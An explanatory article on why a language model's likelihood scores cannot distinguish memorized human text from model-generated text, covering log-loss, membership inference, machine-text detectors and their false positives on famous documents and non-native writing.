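# Why a model's likelihood cannot tell text it has memorized from text a model generated

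## What likelihood measures, and which texts score as familiar

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a large collection of documents to predict each piece of text from the pieces before it, and the trained model writes by repeatedly drawing the next piece from its predictions. Researchers also score texts by the probability, or likelihood, that the model gives them, and take a high likelihood as a sign that a text is familiar to the model. A text can be familiar because the model memorized it in training, or because the same model or a similar one generated it.

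Several kinds of work depend on interpreting such scores correctly. Provenance researchers try to determine where a text came from, including whether a person or a model wrote it and whether a given model trained on it. Anomaly detectors often flag inputs with low likelihood as abnormal. Deception monitors check a model's replies for attempts to mislead. A monitor that relies on token probabilities has to distinguish words the model composed from words it recited and from a prefill, which is text that someone else placed in the reply as if the model had written it.

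### Log-loss and perplexity

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. The chain rule of probability turns these predictions into a probability for the whole text, by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that occur:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_L)=\prod_{t=1}^{L}p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

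Suppose that after the words "The cat" a model gives "sat" a probability of 0.1, then "on" 0.5, then "the" 0.8. The continuation "sat on the" has probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04.

Products like this shrink as texts get longer, so raw probabilities do not allow a fair comparison between a sentence and a page. Log-loss corrects for length by averaging the negative logarithm of each token's probability:

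$$\text{log-loss}=-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Log-loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The three tokens above have log-losses of 2.30, 0.69 and 0.22 nats, an average of 1.07. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log-loss, here 2.92, so the model predicted these tokens about as well as a random guess among three equally likely options would. A low value of either measure means that the model gave the text's tokens high probability on average. The model whose probabilities supply the score is called the target model. Training also minimizes log-loss, as *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) points out.

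A text's likelihood depends on its context. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, then scored the answer without the request. Another model, Falcon, gave it a perplexity well above the average for both human and machine text, because without the request nothing made "capybara" and "astrophysicist" likely together. Conversely, when the prompt contains a text to copy, that text becomes more likely whether or not the model was trained on it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) told a chat model to repeat passages word for word, 3,000 from its training data and 3,000 from outside it, and the model succeeded equally often on both.

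### Surprise at a token and entropy before it

Log-loss averages a quantity called surprise, or surprisal: the negative log-probability of the token that occurred. Entropy describes the prediction before any token occurs. It is the surprise the model should expect if its own probabilities are right:

$$H=-\sum_{v}p_v\log p_v$$

If a model spreads its probability evenly over four tokens, the entropy is 1.39 nats, and each token has a surprisal of 1.39 nats. If it instead gives one token a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, the entropy falls to 0.17 nats. The favored token then has a surprisal of 0.03 nats and each of the others 4.61, so a confident prediction can precede a large surprise. *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (2023) also distinguishes surprisal from entropy in human reading, treating behavior that follows surprisal as responsive and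 behavior that follows entropy as anticipatory.

On text sampled from the model itself, surprise equals entropy on average. G. and Lindsey (2026) use this relation in *From Simulation to Enaction* to study how models process their own output. In the lopsided example, sampling picks the favored token 97% of the time and a rare one 3% of the time, so the average surprise is 0.17 nats, which equals the entropy. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) prove in *LLM Probability Concentration* that as a sampled text gets longer, its log-loss converges to the average entropy along the text.

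Text from another source can have an average log-loss above or below the model's entropy. If people use the three rare tokens 15% of the time, the model's log-loss on their text is 0.72 nats per token, while its entropy stays at 0.17. If people always use the favored token, the log-loss is only 0.03 nats per token, lower than on the model's own samples. In practice, human text usually has a higher log-loss than the model's samples, but this is not mathematically necessary.

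### Two tasks and two ways of scoring them

Membership inference is the task of deciding whether a given text was in a model's training data; a text that was in the data is called a member. Machine-text detection is the task of deciding whether a person or a model wrote a text. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, write both tasks as choices between two hypotheses, but the tasks differ in what is held fixed. In detection, the model is fixed, and the text came either from the distribution of human writing or from the model's distribution. In membership inference, the text is fixed, and the model was trained either on some random dataset or on that dataset with the text added.

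The simplest method for both tasks is nevertheless the same, which is to compute the log-loss and flag the text if the loss is below a threshold. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for membership inference, traces the threshold's use for that task to work from 2018, and Guo and Yu (2023), in *AuthentiGPT*, describe low perplexity as a common indicator of machine text. Koike and colleagues also prove, under idealized assumptions, that the same test is best for both tasks.

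Researchers usually grade a method by its AUC, the chance that a random positive case outscores a random negative one. For example, three members might have log-losses of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.6, and three non-members 1.8, 2.2 and 3.0. If a lower log-loss counts as a higher score, the member outscores the non-member in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. As Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) explain in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, a value near 0 means that the scores separate the groups well but in the wrong order.

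AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a user has to pick one. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that a method wrongly flags at that threshold. Flagging everything below 2.0 in the example catches two of the three members and one of the three non-members, a false positive rate of 33%. Even at a rate of 1%, a detector would wrongly flag 100 of 10,000 honest essay writers. Hans and colleagues therefore argue that AUC alone is inadequate for evaluating detectors, and they report detection at a false positive rate of 0.01%. They find that a method's AUC often has little to do with how many machine texts it catches at false positive rates below 1%.

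### Five kinds of text

Texts with quite different histories can get the same score. Comparisons in this field mostly involve five of these histories.

| Kind of text | Writer | In the target's training data? | Log-loss under the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| New human text | A person | No | Depends on how predictable the text is |
| Human text seen once | A person | Yes, one copy | Close to that of new human text |
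| Memorized human text | A person | Yes, usually many copies | Low |
| The target's own output | The target model | Normally no | Close to the model's entropy; low after post-training or at low temperature |
| Another model's output | A different model | Normally no | From very low to as high as human text |

"In the training data" needs some tolerance. Cooper and colleagues count a near-duplicate of a training passage as a member, on the ground that the model has already processed its content and a changed comma does not alter that. "Memorized" needs a comparison. The cleanest one, counterfactual memorization, sets models trained with a text against models trained without it. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy in language models, states it as a difference of averages, which for a whole text $x$ of $L$ tokens is

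$$\text{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\tfrac{1}{L}\log p(x)\,\middle|\,x\in\text{training}\right]-\mathbb{E}\!\left[\tfrac{1}{L}\log p(x)\,\middle|\,x\notin\text{training}\right]$$

Both sets of models train on the same kind of data, so whatever they could learn about the text from other documents cancels out. A diary entry might have a log-loss of 2.4 nats under models that never trained on it and 0.4 under models that did, so its memorization is 2.0 nats. The continuation "4, 5, 6" after "1, 2, 3" might score 0.1 nats either way, so its memorization is zero. A single model's log-loss would make the counting sequence look more familiar than the diary. *OLMo-Detect* describes the same weakness in plain likelihood attacks, which mix up memorized text with text that is predictable anyway.

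### Why repetition lowers log-loss

Each time a text appears in training, the model is adjusted to lower its log-loss on that text. Further copies adjust the model in the same direction, while the rest of the data adjusts it in other directions. Koike and colleagues consider the limiting case of a model with unlimited capacity and perfect training, which gives every text a probability equal to its share of the training set. In that case, sixteen copies would make a text sixteen times as probable as one copy would, and lower its total log-loss by 2.77 nats. Real models are far from this limit, but repetition still increases memorization. *FictionalQA* (2025) calls this effect the most widely corroborated result in the literature, and *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that the share of strings a model could be made to reproduce grew roughly with the logarithm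 of the number of copies.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, measured the effect by experiment. They inserted passages into the training data of their own models between 0 and 256 times and chose the number for each passage at random, so that easy passages could not end up with more copies than hard ones. For passages from little-read books, and a model of 8 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens, ranking by log-loss alone gave these results against passages that the model never trained on:

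| Copies in training | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.0 |

Inserting a passage once barely changed its log-loss. Human text seen once therefore needs its own category, because it is in the training data but scores like text that is not. Memorization also depended on the length of the training run and on when the passage appeared. The same insertions produced weaker memorization in a training run of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion, and in smaller models, memorization of passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end.

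### Why generated text scores low

Temperature is a setting that reshapes the model's probabilities before each token is drawn. At temperature $T$, the program raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Values below 1 favor tokens that were already likely, and at the limit of zero the model always outputs its top choice. The scorer normally uses the unmodified probabilities, so text generated at a low temperature looks unusually predictable. For three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected log-loss is 1.03 nats when sampling at temperature 1, 0.91 at temperature 0.5, and 0.69 when always taking the top token.

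Dubois and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to generate texts from the prompts that matched 2,000 human texts. Average perplexity was 2.64 at temperature 0.5, 4.10 at 0.7 and 11.07 at 0.9, compared with 14.32 for the human texts. At temperature 1.0 it was 38.08, so the model's unmodified output scored as less familiar than human writing. This is probably partly because they had removed the prompts from the generated texts. Sampling at temperature 1 also draws unlikely tokens as often as the model's probabilities dictate, which human writers don't necessarily do. The log-loss of generated text therefore depends heavily on how it is generated.

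Post-training, the further training that turns a "base" model into an assistant, narrows the model's distribution. Yang and colleagues measure this with the exponential of the average entropy, which they interpret as the effective number of choices per token. Post-training cut this number by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a reply. Since the log-loss of sampled text tracks entropy, the overall reduction corresponds to a drop of roughly 0.7 to 1.6 nats per token. Reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on rewards for its answers, contributes to the narrowing. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports a steady fall in the entropy of the reply's first token. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) measured the perplexity of models' own replies directly and also found them increasingly deterministic.

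Text from other models does not always score as familiar. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) compared human texts, which had a perplexity of 43.03, with machine rephrasings. Those from LLaMA, which writes from left to right, scored 18.37. Those from LLaDA, a diffusion model that fills in masked text over several passes, scored 44.62 and were indistinguishable from the human originals on this measure.

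Entropy doesn't cleanly distinguish a model's own output from other text either. G. and Lindsey gave five post-trained models answers to the same prompts, and each model's entropy was lowest on its own answers. The gap reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models of about 70 billion parameters, was close to zero at about 2 billion, and was absent in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B. But they note that memorized data also yields low entropy.

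### When a model recites

The categories overlap when the target model reproduces text it has memorized. If asked for a famous speech, for example, it may produce the speech word for word. A person wrote that text and the model also generated it, and its log-loss is low whichever way it is classified.

A model does not always recite the text it has memorized. For 50-token passages from books, Cooper and colleagues found that a probability as small as 10⁻²⁷ could be evidence of memorization in Llama 3.1 70B. That probability corresponds to a log-loss of about 1.24 nats per token, and nobody could sample the model often enough to see it generate such a passage.

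When a model recites memorized text, the right label depends on the user's purpose. Hans and colleagues' detector classified the US Constitution as machine-generated. They observe that such a verdict may be acceptable or even welcome when searching for plagiarism, but unwelcome when removing generated text from a training corpus.

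## Why one score cannot identify its cause

Suppose that a post-trained target model scores five texts, one of each kind, and gives them these invented log-losses:

| Kind of text | Log-loss (nats per token) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| New human text | 3.0 | 20.1 |
| Human text seen once | 2.9 | 18.2 |
| Memorized human text | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The target's own output | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Another model's output | 1.1 | 3.0 |

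A threshold of 2.0 nats separates the two unfamiliar human texts from the rest, and a threshold of 1.0 also excludes the other model's output. But no threshold separates the memorized text from the target model's own output, because both have a log-loss of 0.8 nats. Converting to perplexity doesn't help, because equal log-losses give equal perplexities.

A log-loss of 0.8 is strong evidence that a text is not ordinary new human writing. But if memorized text and the model's own output are equally likely to score 0.8, then by Bayes' rule the score does not change the odds between them. Suppose a publisher checks a pile of submissions in which memorized passages outnumber the model's output nine to one. Of the memorized and generated texts that score 0.8, 90% are memorized. In a pile with the opposite proportions, only 10% are. The publisher therefore has to know the proportions in the pile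 to tell how likely a text with that score is to be memorized. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) applies Bayes' rule to continuations of a prompt and finds a similar ambiguity. A continuation can be likely because it is common everywhere, like the name "John Doe", or because training linked it to that particular prompt.

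### Human text and own output under a perfect model

The table simply assumes that own output scores low. To see whether it must, write $P_M(x)$ for the probability that the target model gives a whole text $x$, and $P_Q(x)$ for the text's probability under the true distribution of human writing, which nobody can observe directly. In the target's own samples at temperature 1, surprise equals entropy on average, so for whole texts of $L$ tokens

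$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_M}\!\left[-\tfrac{1}{L}\log P_M(x)\right]=\tfrac{1}{L}H(P_M)$$

With human text, one distribution produces the text and another scores it. The surprise then splits into two parts:

$$-\log P_M(x)=-\log P_Q(x)+\log\frac{P_Q(x)}{P_M(x)}$$

Averaging over human texts gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_Q}\!\left[-\tfrac{1}{L}\log P_M(x)\right]=\tfrac{1}{L}H(P_Q)+\tfrac{1}{L}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Q\,\|\,P_M)$$

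The first term is the entropy of human writing, the surprise that would remain for a reader who knew its true distribution. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra surprise from using the model's distribution instead of the true one. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

In the earlier example, the model gives one token a probability of 0.97, and people use the three rare tokens 15% of the time. If they use those three equally often, the model's log-loss of 0.72 nats on human text is the sum of 0.59 nats of entropy in the human text and 0.13 nats of KL divergence.

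If a model were perfect, its samples would follow the same distribution as human texts, so $P_M$ would equal $P_Q$. The KL divergence would be zero, and both expected log-losses would equal the entropy of human writing. The spread of scores around that average would also be the same for both kinds of text. Generated text therefore need not have low perplexity.

An imperfect model can err in either direction. Subtracting the two expectations gives the average amount by which human text scores above the model's own output:

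$$\tfrac{1}{L}\left[H(P_Q)-H(P_M)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Q\,\|\,P_M)\right]$$

The KL term always raises the model's log-loss on human text, but the difference in entropy can be positive or negative. If we swap the two distributions in the example, so that the model's text is more varied than the human text, the model's log-loss is 0.25 nats on human text and 0.59 on its own samples. The model therefore assigns a higher average log-likelihood to human text than to its own output.

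On average, a model's output has a log-loss under that model at least as low as under any other model. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) derives this for toy models with independent tokens, and it holds in general because the KL divergence is never negative. But this result compares different models on the same texts, whereas a detector that thresholds log-loss compares different texts under the same model, where there is no such guarantee.

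### What lowers the log-loss of real output

Contrary to expectation, measurements on base models mostly show higher perplexity on a model's own text than on human text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared four models' perplexity on human test text with the exponential of their entropy on long generations, which is the average perplexity of a model's own text. The generated text had higher perplexity for all four models. GPT-2 had the values 61.2 for generated text and 23.7 for human text, a difference of 0.95 nats per token. The smallest gap among the four models was between 34.7 for generated text and 28.1 for human text.

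The likely reason is that errors accumulate. A model is trained to continue human text, but when it generates, it continues its own text, including any odd tokens it has sampled. An odd context makes its next predictions less certain. Braverman and colleagues also prove that a small error at each step guarantees little about long generations. For texts of 1,000 words, an average KL divergence of 0.001 nats per word is enough to push their worst-case bound above the largest entropy any model could have.

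The pattern has persisted in much larger models. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested four model families, from 0.4 to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles, short stories and programming solutions. Each model received the first 128 tokens of each human text and continued it at temperature 1. The entropy of the continuations was well above the log-loss on the human originals, and the gap grew as the continuations got longer. Missing prompts can't explain this result, because the models kept the opening of each text as context, but they might explain the high perplexity that Dubois and colleagues found at temperature 1.

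Larger models were only slightly better calibrated on prose. The calibration error, meaning the gap between entropy and log-loss, shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.05 on the two prose datasets and −0.3 on code. At those rates, a model ten times larger would have a gap about 11% smaller on prose and 50% smaller on code. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to rare tokens. Prose has a longer tail of rare items than code, so a model trained on more prose still sees many items only once, and sampling one of them can degrade the text that follows.

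Lower temperatures and instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, reverse the gap. In the same experiments, both reduced the entropy of the models' output and raised their log-loss on human text. In the largest instruction-tuned models, entropy fell below log-loss on human text, so these models assigned higher likelihood, on average, to their own output than to human writing.

Cutting off unlikely tokens probably also affects how entropy changes as an output gets longer. Yang and colleagues sampled at each step only from the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability, and found that entropy usually fell over the output, in both a base model and a post-trained one. Cao and colleagues kept every token and saw entropy rise. The tasks also differed, but the cutoff removes the rare tokens that Cao and colleagues suspect cause the rise.

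The 0.8 for own output in the invented table therefore comes from post-training and decoding. Imperfect fit alone does not produce it, and in base models has tended to have the opposite effect. A model also doesn't have to be perfect to give human and generated text equal scores. Braverman and colleagues prove that raising the probability of every whole text to the same power and rescaling makes an imperfect model's entropy match its log-loss on human text, provided the power is the one that gives the lowest log-loss on human text. Nobody can do this exactly for a real language model, because it requires summing over all possible texts, but the proof shows that the gap between human and generated text can disappear while the model still makes errors.

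### One best test for two tasks

The proof by Koike and colleagues that machine-text detection and membership inference share one best test starts with detection, which is a choice between $P_Q$ and $P_M$ as the source of a text. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result from 1933, covers choices between two fully specified distributions. It states that, at any given false positive rate, the test that catches the most positive cases is the one that flags a text when its likelihood ratio is high enough. The likelihood ratio is the text's probability under one distribution divided by its probability under the other:

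$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{P_M(x)}{P_Q(x)}$$

Membership inference takes more work to analyze because its hypotheses are about how the model was trained. Under the first hypothesis, developers trained the model on $N$ texts drawn at random from human writing. Under the second, they drew $N-1$ texts at random and added $x$. The proof assumes that the model has unlimited capacity and is trained perfectly, so if $k$ of the $N$ training texts are copies of $x$, then $P_M(x)=k/N$.

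They next show that once the number of copies of $x$ is known, the rest of the model contains no further evidence, because the remaining training texts are random draws from human writing under both hypotheses. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *White-box vs Black-box*, for models that included image classifiers. They found that, under a few assumptions about the distribution of trained parameters, the best membership test depends only on the loss, so access to the model's internals adds nothing.

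The problem is now to compare two probabilities of seeing $k$ copies. Let $q=P_Q(x)$. Under the first hypothesis, the number of copies has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $N$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. Under the second, it is one plus the number of heads in $N-1$ tosses. For $k\geq 1$, dividing the second probability by the first gives

$$\frac{\binom{N-1}{k-1}q^{k-1}(1-q)^{N-k}}{\binom{N}{k}q^{k}(1-q)^{N-k}}=\frac{k}{Nq}=\frac{P_M(x)}{P_Q(x)}$$

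This ratio, which is also the one used in detection, compares the actual number of copies, $k$, with the number expected by chance, $Nq$. Suppose a training set of a million texts contains one copy of a license notice and one copy of a diary entry. If the probability that a randomly chosen human text is that notice is one in a million, the expected number of copies is one and the ratio is 1, so the copy is no evidence that anyone added the notice on purpose. If the probability for the diary entry is one in a trillion, the ratio is a million.

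The last step limits how well any such test can do. Koike and colleagues measure its advantage, which is the improvement over random guessing when both hypotheses are equally likely beforehand. The advantage is half the total variation distance between $P_M$ and $P_Q$, where that distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of texts. Pinsker's inequality limits this distance to $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, so

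$$\text{advantage}\leq\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Q\,\|\,P_M)}{8}}$$

If the KL divergence over a whole text is 0.02 nats, a detector's advantage over guessing is at most 0.05, so even the best detector is right at most 55% of the time. If the model matches human writing perfectly, the advantage is zero. But the divergence adds up over a text, and once it reaches 2 nats the bound is 0.5, the largest advantage any test can have. A gap of 0.01 nats per token reaches 2 nats in 200 tokens, so the bound is useful mainly for short texts or extremely good models.

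The bound also fits detection better than membership inference. The two hypotheses in detection are $P_M$ and $P_Q$, but in membership inference they are two distributions over trained models. The distance between $P_M$ and $P_Q$ is not the distance between those two distributions, so applying the bound to membership inference requires a further argument.

### How far real models are from the assumptions

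A model that fits its training set perfectly, in the sense of the proof, gives zero probability to every text outside that set. It could only output exact copies of its training texts, and any text with a non-zero probability would have to be one of them. The KL divergence in the advantage bound would be infinite, because the training set always lacks some possible human texts.

Real models generalize. They give some probability to every text, and $P_M(x)$ depends on everything in training that resembles $x$ as well as on the copies of $x$ itself, so we can no longer infer the number of copies from the probability. Koike and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually train on their data in a single pass, and that other statistics may then be better than $P_M(x)$ for inferring membership. They treat the theorem as a framework for comparing methods, and in their experiments, methods that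 worked well on one task tended to work well on the other.

A single training pass on a text is hard to detect from log-loss because it lowers the log-loss by far less than human texts differ from one another. In the invented table, one pass lowers a text's log-loss from 3.0 to 2.9 nats per token, which makes a 100-token text about 22,000 times as probable. But if the log-losses of texts the model trained on once and texts it did not train on each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, ranking texts by log-loss gives an AUC of 0.56. Wei and colleagues measured a similar AUC for texts inserted into the training data once.

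Dividing the model's likelihood by $P_Q(x)$, the probability of the text $x$ as human writing, would remove the variation that arises because some texts are more predictable than others, but nobody knows the true value of $P_Q$. A plain log-loss threshold leaves out this denominator, so it matches the best test only if all the texts being compared are equally probable as human writing.

### Memorized against generated

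Both tests in the theorem use the same statistic. A high ratio favors "the model wrote this" over "a person wrote this" in detection, and "the model trained on this" over "it did not" in membership inference. A high ratio therefore supports both conclusions and can't be used to choose between them.

Choosing between them is a third test. Suppose a text arrives with a low log-loss, and the only possibilities are that someone copied it from the training set or that the target model generated it. The Neyman–Pearson lemma applies again and calls for the ratio

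$$\frac{P(x\mid\text{copied from the training set})}{P_M(x)}$$

The target model supplies only the denominator. If the copier picks a training text at random, the numerator is the fraction of texts in the training set that are copies of $x$. Calculating it requires access to that set. If the copier prefers certain texts, as a student looking for a famous speech would, the numerator also depends on those preferences. Neither the fraction nor the preferences can be determined from $P_M(x)$.

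The ratio is always 1 for the theorem's ideal model, because sampling from that model and copying a random training text are the same process. No test could then do better than guessing, and better training would only bring a real model closer to this ideal case.

In a real model the ratio can strongly favor either copying or generation, but the log-loss does not determine which. Suppose two texts of 100 tokens each have a log-loss of 0.8 nats per token, and therefore a probability of about $2\times10^{-35}$. The first makes up 100 of a billion training texts, so a random copier would pick it with probability $10^{-7}$, and the ratio favors copying by a factor of more than $10^{27}$. The second is not in the training set, so its numerator is zero and the model must have generated it. Because the scores are the same, only how often each text occurs in the training data distinguishes the two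 cases.

An investigator without the training data might use membership inference to estimate whether the model was trained on the text. But a membership test based on log-loss only reuses the same likelihood score.

The ratio is less extreme when the case includes a prompt. Given the first line of a famous speech, a model may recite the rest with a probability close to one. So does a person who copies the rest of the speech, which means the ratio is near 1 even for someone who has the training data. That person can easily establish whether the words come from the training set, but cannot easily establish whether the model produced this particular copy.

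Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, searched a model's training data for sequences the model had generated with high probability. They had Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, write 800 continuations of Wikipedia excerpts on four technical subjects. They collected every run of six tokens in which each token had a probability of at least 0.9, which means a log-loss of at most 0.11 nats. Only 41% of these 4,701 runs appeared in the training data, with a range from 25% for nuclear physics to 67% for drugs. If a very low log-loss indicated copying, almost all of them should have appeared there.

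The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the search tool split text into tokens differently from the model and could miss exact matches. But a match is weak evidence of memorization when the phrase is common, and half the runs about drugs occurred dozens of times or more in the training data. About a fifth of all runs repeated part of the prompt, which lowers log-loss whether or not the model trained on the text.

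When Wuhrmann and colleagues lowered the decoding temperature from 0.7 to 0.2 for the genetics prompts, the number of low-perplexity runs rose from 1,337 to 8,787. Part of that increase is automatic, since they computed the probabilities after applying the temperature. But the share of runs that matched the training data fell only slightly, from 36% to 33%, so most of the additional runs did not match it.

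### What "cannot" means here

When a text's log-loss falls in the range that memorized texts and the target model's own outputs share, that score cannot identify which group the text came from. The two groups can still have different averages. Suppose that memorized texts average 0.6 nats and the model's outputs average 0.8, both with a standard deviation of 0.3. With a thousand labeled texts from each group, the difference between the averages is easy to detect. But a single text that scores 0.8 is only 1.25 times as likely to come from the model's outputs as from the memorized texts, and ranking individual texts by log-loss gives an AUC of 0.68. The averages also depend on the prompts, the temperature and the choice of memorized texts, so a difference measured in one setting may shrink or reverse in another.

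Strongly memorized text is the most likely to be mistaken for generated text, because weakly memorized text often scores like ordinary human writing and is never flagged. Text that appears many times in the training data is also hard to classify. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) compared training sequences that a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model had memorized with others that it had not. Perplexity separated the two groups well when sequences had few copies in the training data, with the largest difference at six copies. Among highly duplicated sequences, the two groups had nearly identical perplexities, so low perplexity was a poor guide to whether a sequence had been memorized, let alone whether a model had generated it.

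The claim also concerns only the log-loss as a single number, not everything in the model's predictions. A text in which half the tokens have a loss of 0.1 nats and half have a loss of 1.5 has the same log-loss as one in which every token has a loss of 0.8. Averaging can hide even a decisive token. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* with models that copy strings of zeros and ones. A model may copy a long run of zeros correctly but fail on the same run with a one at the end. As the strings get longer, the perplexities of the correct and incorrect copies become almost equal, because one error has little weight in the average.

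Knowing the model's sampling temperature can also narrow the possible causes. Suppose the model's most likely token has a probability of 0.97 at each of 500 positions, and the text contains that token every time. Sampling at temperature 1 would produce about 15 less likely tokens on average, and the chance of producing none is about one in four million. An investigator who knew that the model always ran at temperature 1 could therefore rule out ordinary sampling and suspect memorized text. At temperature zero, however, the model always picks the most likely token, so text it generated would show the same pattern.

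## Memorized human text that is flagged as machine-written

The simplest machine-text detector labels a text machine-written if its perplexity under the target model is below a cutoff. Human text that the model has memorized can also have a perplexity below the cutoff.

Suppose a detector labels text machine-written when the target model's average log-loss is below 2.0 nats per token, a perplexity of 7.4, and someone submits the preamble to the US Constitution. The opening is hard to predict, so the loss might be 5 nats on "We", 3 on "the" and 1 on "People". After that, a model trained on hundreds of copies gives each token a probability of about 0.95, a loss of 0.05 nats. The total over 60 tokens is about 12 nats, or 0.20 per token, which is a perplexity of 1.2. This is far below the cutoff, so the detector labels the preamble machine-written. It uses only token probabilities, so the preamble's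 1787 date doesn't affect the result.

### The Constitution and other famous documents

A screenshot that spread online in April 2023 showed GPTZero, a commercial detector, labeling part of the US Constitution "likely to be written entirely by AI". *Why AI detectors think the US Constitution was written by AI* (Ars Technica, 2023) reported that another detector, ZeroGPT, also flagged the text, while OpenAI's own classifier rated it unclear. Passages from the Bible were also flagged as machine-written. Edward Tian, who created GPTZero, explained that the Constitution appears repeatedly in the training data of many language models, so the models learn to generate similar text, and GPTZero flags text that models are likely to generate.

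Tian's explanation is consistent with the fact that repeating a text in training lowers a model's log-loss on it, but the article reports no test of the explanation. GPTZero also combined perplexity with "burstiness", the variation in sentence length and structure, in a neural network trained on human and machine writing. A proper test would compare models trained with and without the Constitution, though it would be easier to score an obscure document in the same style.

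The Dallas Express unintentionally ran a rough test of whether memorization or style triggers a detector. ZeroGPT rated the Texas Declaration of Independence nearly 90% machine-written, but rated Sam Houston's inaugural address, from the same year, 0%. If formal political prose of the 1830s were enough to trigger the detector, both texts should have scored high. The difference is consistent with memorization if the Declaration has many more copies online, but one pair of documents is weak evidence.

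ZeroGPT also flags much less famous human texts as machine-written. In a test by the student newspaper WJ Pitch (2025), it rated the US Declaration of Independence 97.75% machine-written, but it also rated Joe Biden's 2021 inaugural address 75.67%. The Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* (2026) tested ten of the Guild's own articles from 2022 or earlier, and ZeroGPT rated one of them, a notice congratulating a Pulitzer Prize winner, 76.3% machine-written. Such a notice is unlikely to recur in training data the way the Constitution does.

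### Plain prose that nobody memorized

Human text can also have low perplexity because its writer uses common words in common orders. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the eighth-graders' essays as machine-written. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

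Both sets of essays came from public websites, so presence on the web can't explain the gap between their false positive rates. Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the TOEFL essays with vocabulary closer to a native speaker's, which raised perplexity and cut the false positive rate to 11.8%. When they had it simplify the eighth-graders' vocabulary, perplexity fell and the detectors flagged 56.7% of the results. The predictability of the wording explains both changes. ChatGPT's editing alone can't, because it edited both sets and the detectors flagged only the simplified essays more often.

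A larger comparison leaves less room for such doubts but shows a weaker effect. Liang and colleagues examined the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted at a 2023 machine learning conference, all submitted before ChatGPT's release. They found that abstracts by authors based in countries where English is not the native language had lower perplexity than the others (p = 0.035).

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, provide further evidence against memorization as a general explanation. They tested detectors on unedited manuscripts that non-native writers had sent to an editing service between 2018 and 2022. These drafts are unlikely to be in any model's training data, yet a plain log-likelihood detector flagged 99.8% of them. That figure depends on an arbitrary choice, because Park and colleagues rescaled every detector's output to run from 0 to 1 and used the same cutoff of 0.5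 for each. Binoculars, a method that compares two models' predictions, flagged almost none of the drafts at that cutoff.

Professional editing pushed the log-likelihood scores slightly further toward "machine", and heavier editing pushed them more. Liang and colleagues found what looks like the opposite when they made essays sound more native. The results probably differ because correcting grammatical errors lowers perplexity, by replacing surprising tokens with expected ones, while a richer vocabulary raises it.

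Predictability can affect a detector even if its developers never compute perplexity. In *MAGE*, Yafu Li, Qintong Li and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on labeled human and machine texts from nine collections and tested them on a tenth, rotating through all ten. The classifiers, built on a language model called Longformer, caught 98.75% of the machine texts but flagged 61.95% of the human ones as machine-written.

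Li and colleagues measured each text's perplexity with the original Longformer, which had not been trained to detect machine text, to see what distinguished the errors. The wrongly flagged human texts had much lower perplexity than correctly classified human texts, and about the same perplexity as correctly flagged machine texts. Machine texts that the classifiers missed had unusually high perplexity. The classifiers had apparently learned to treat predictability as a sign of machine authorship.

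### Which errors memorization explains

Memorization probably explains the flags on the Constitution and the Bible, since both exist in enormous numbers of copies. It does not explain the flags on the TOEFL essays or the unpublished manuscripts.

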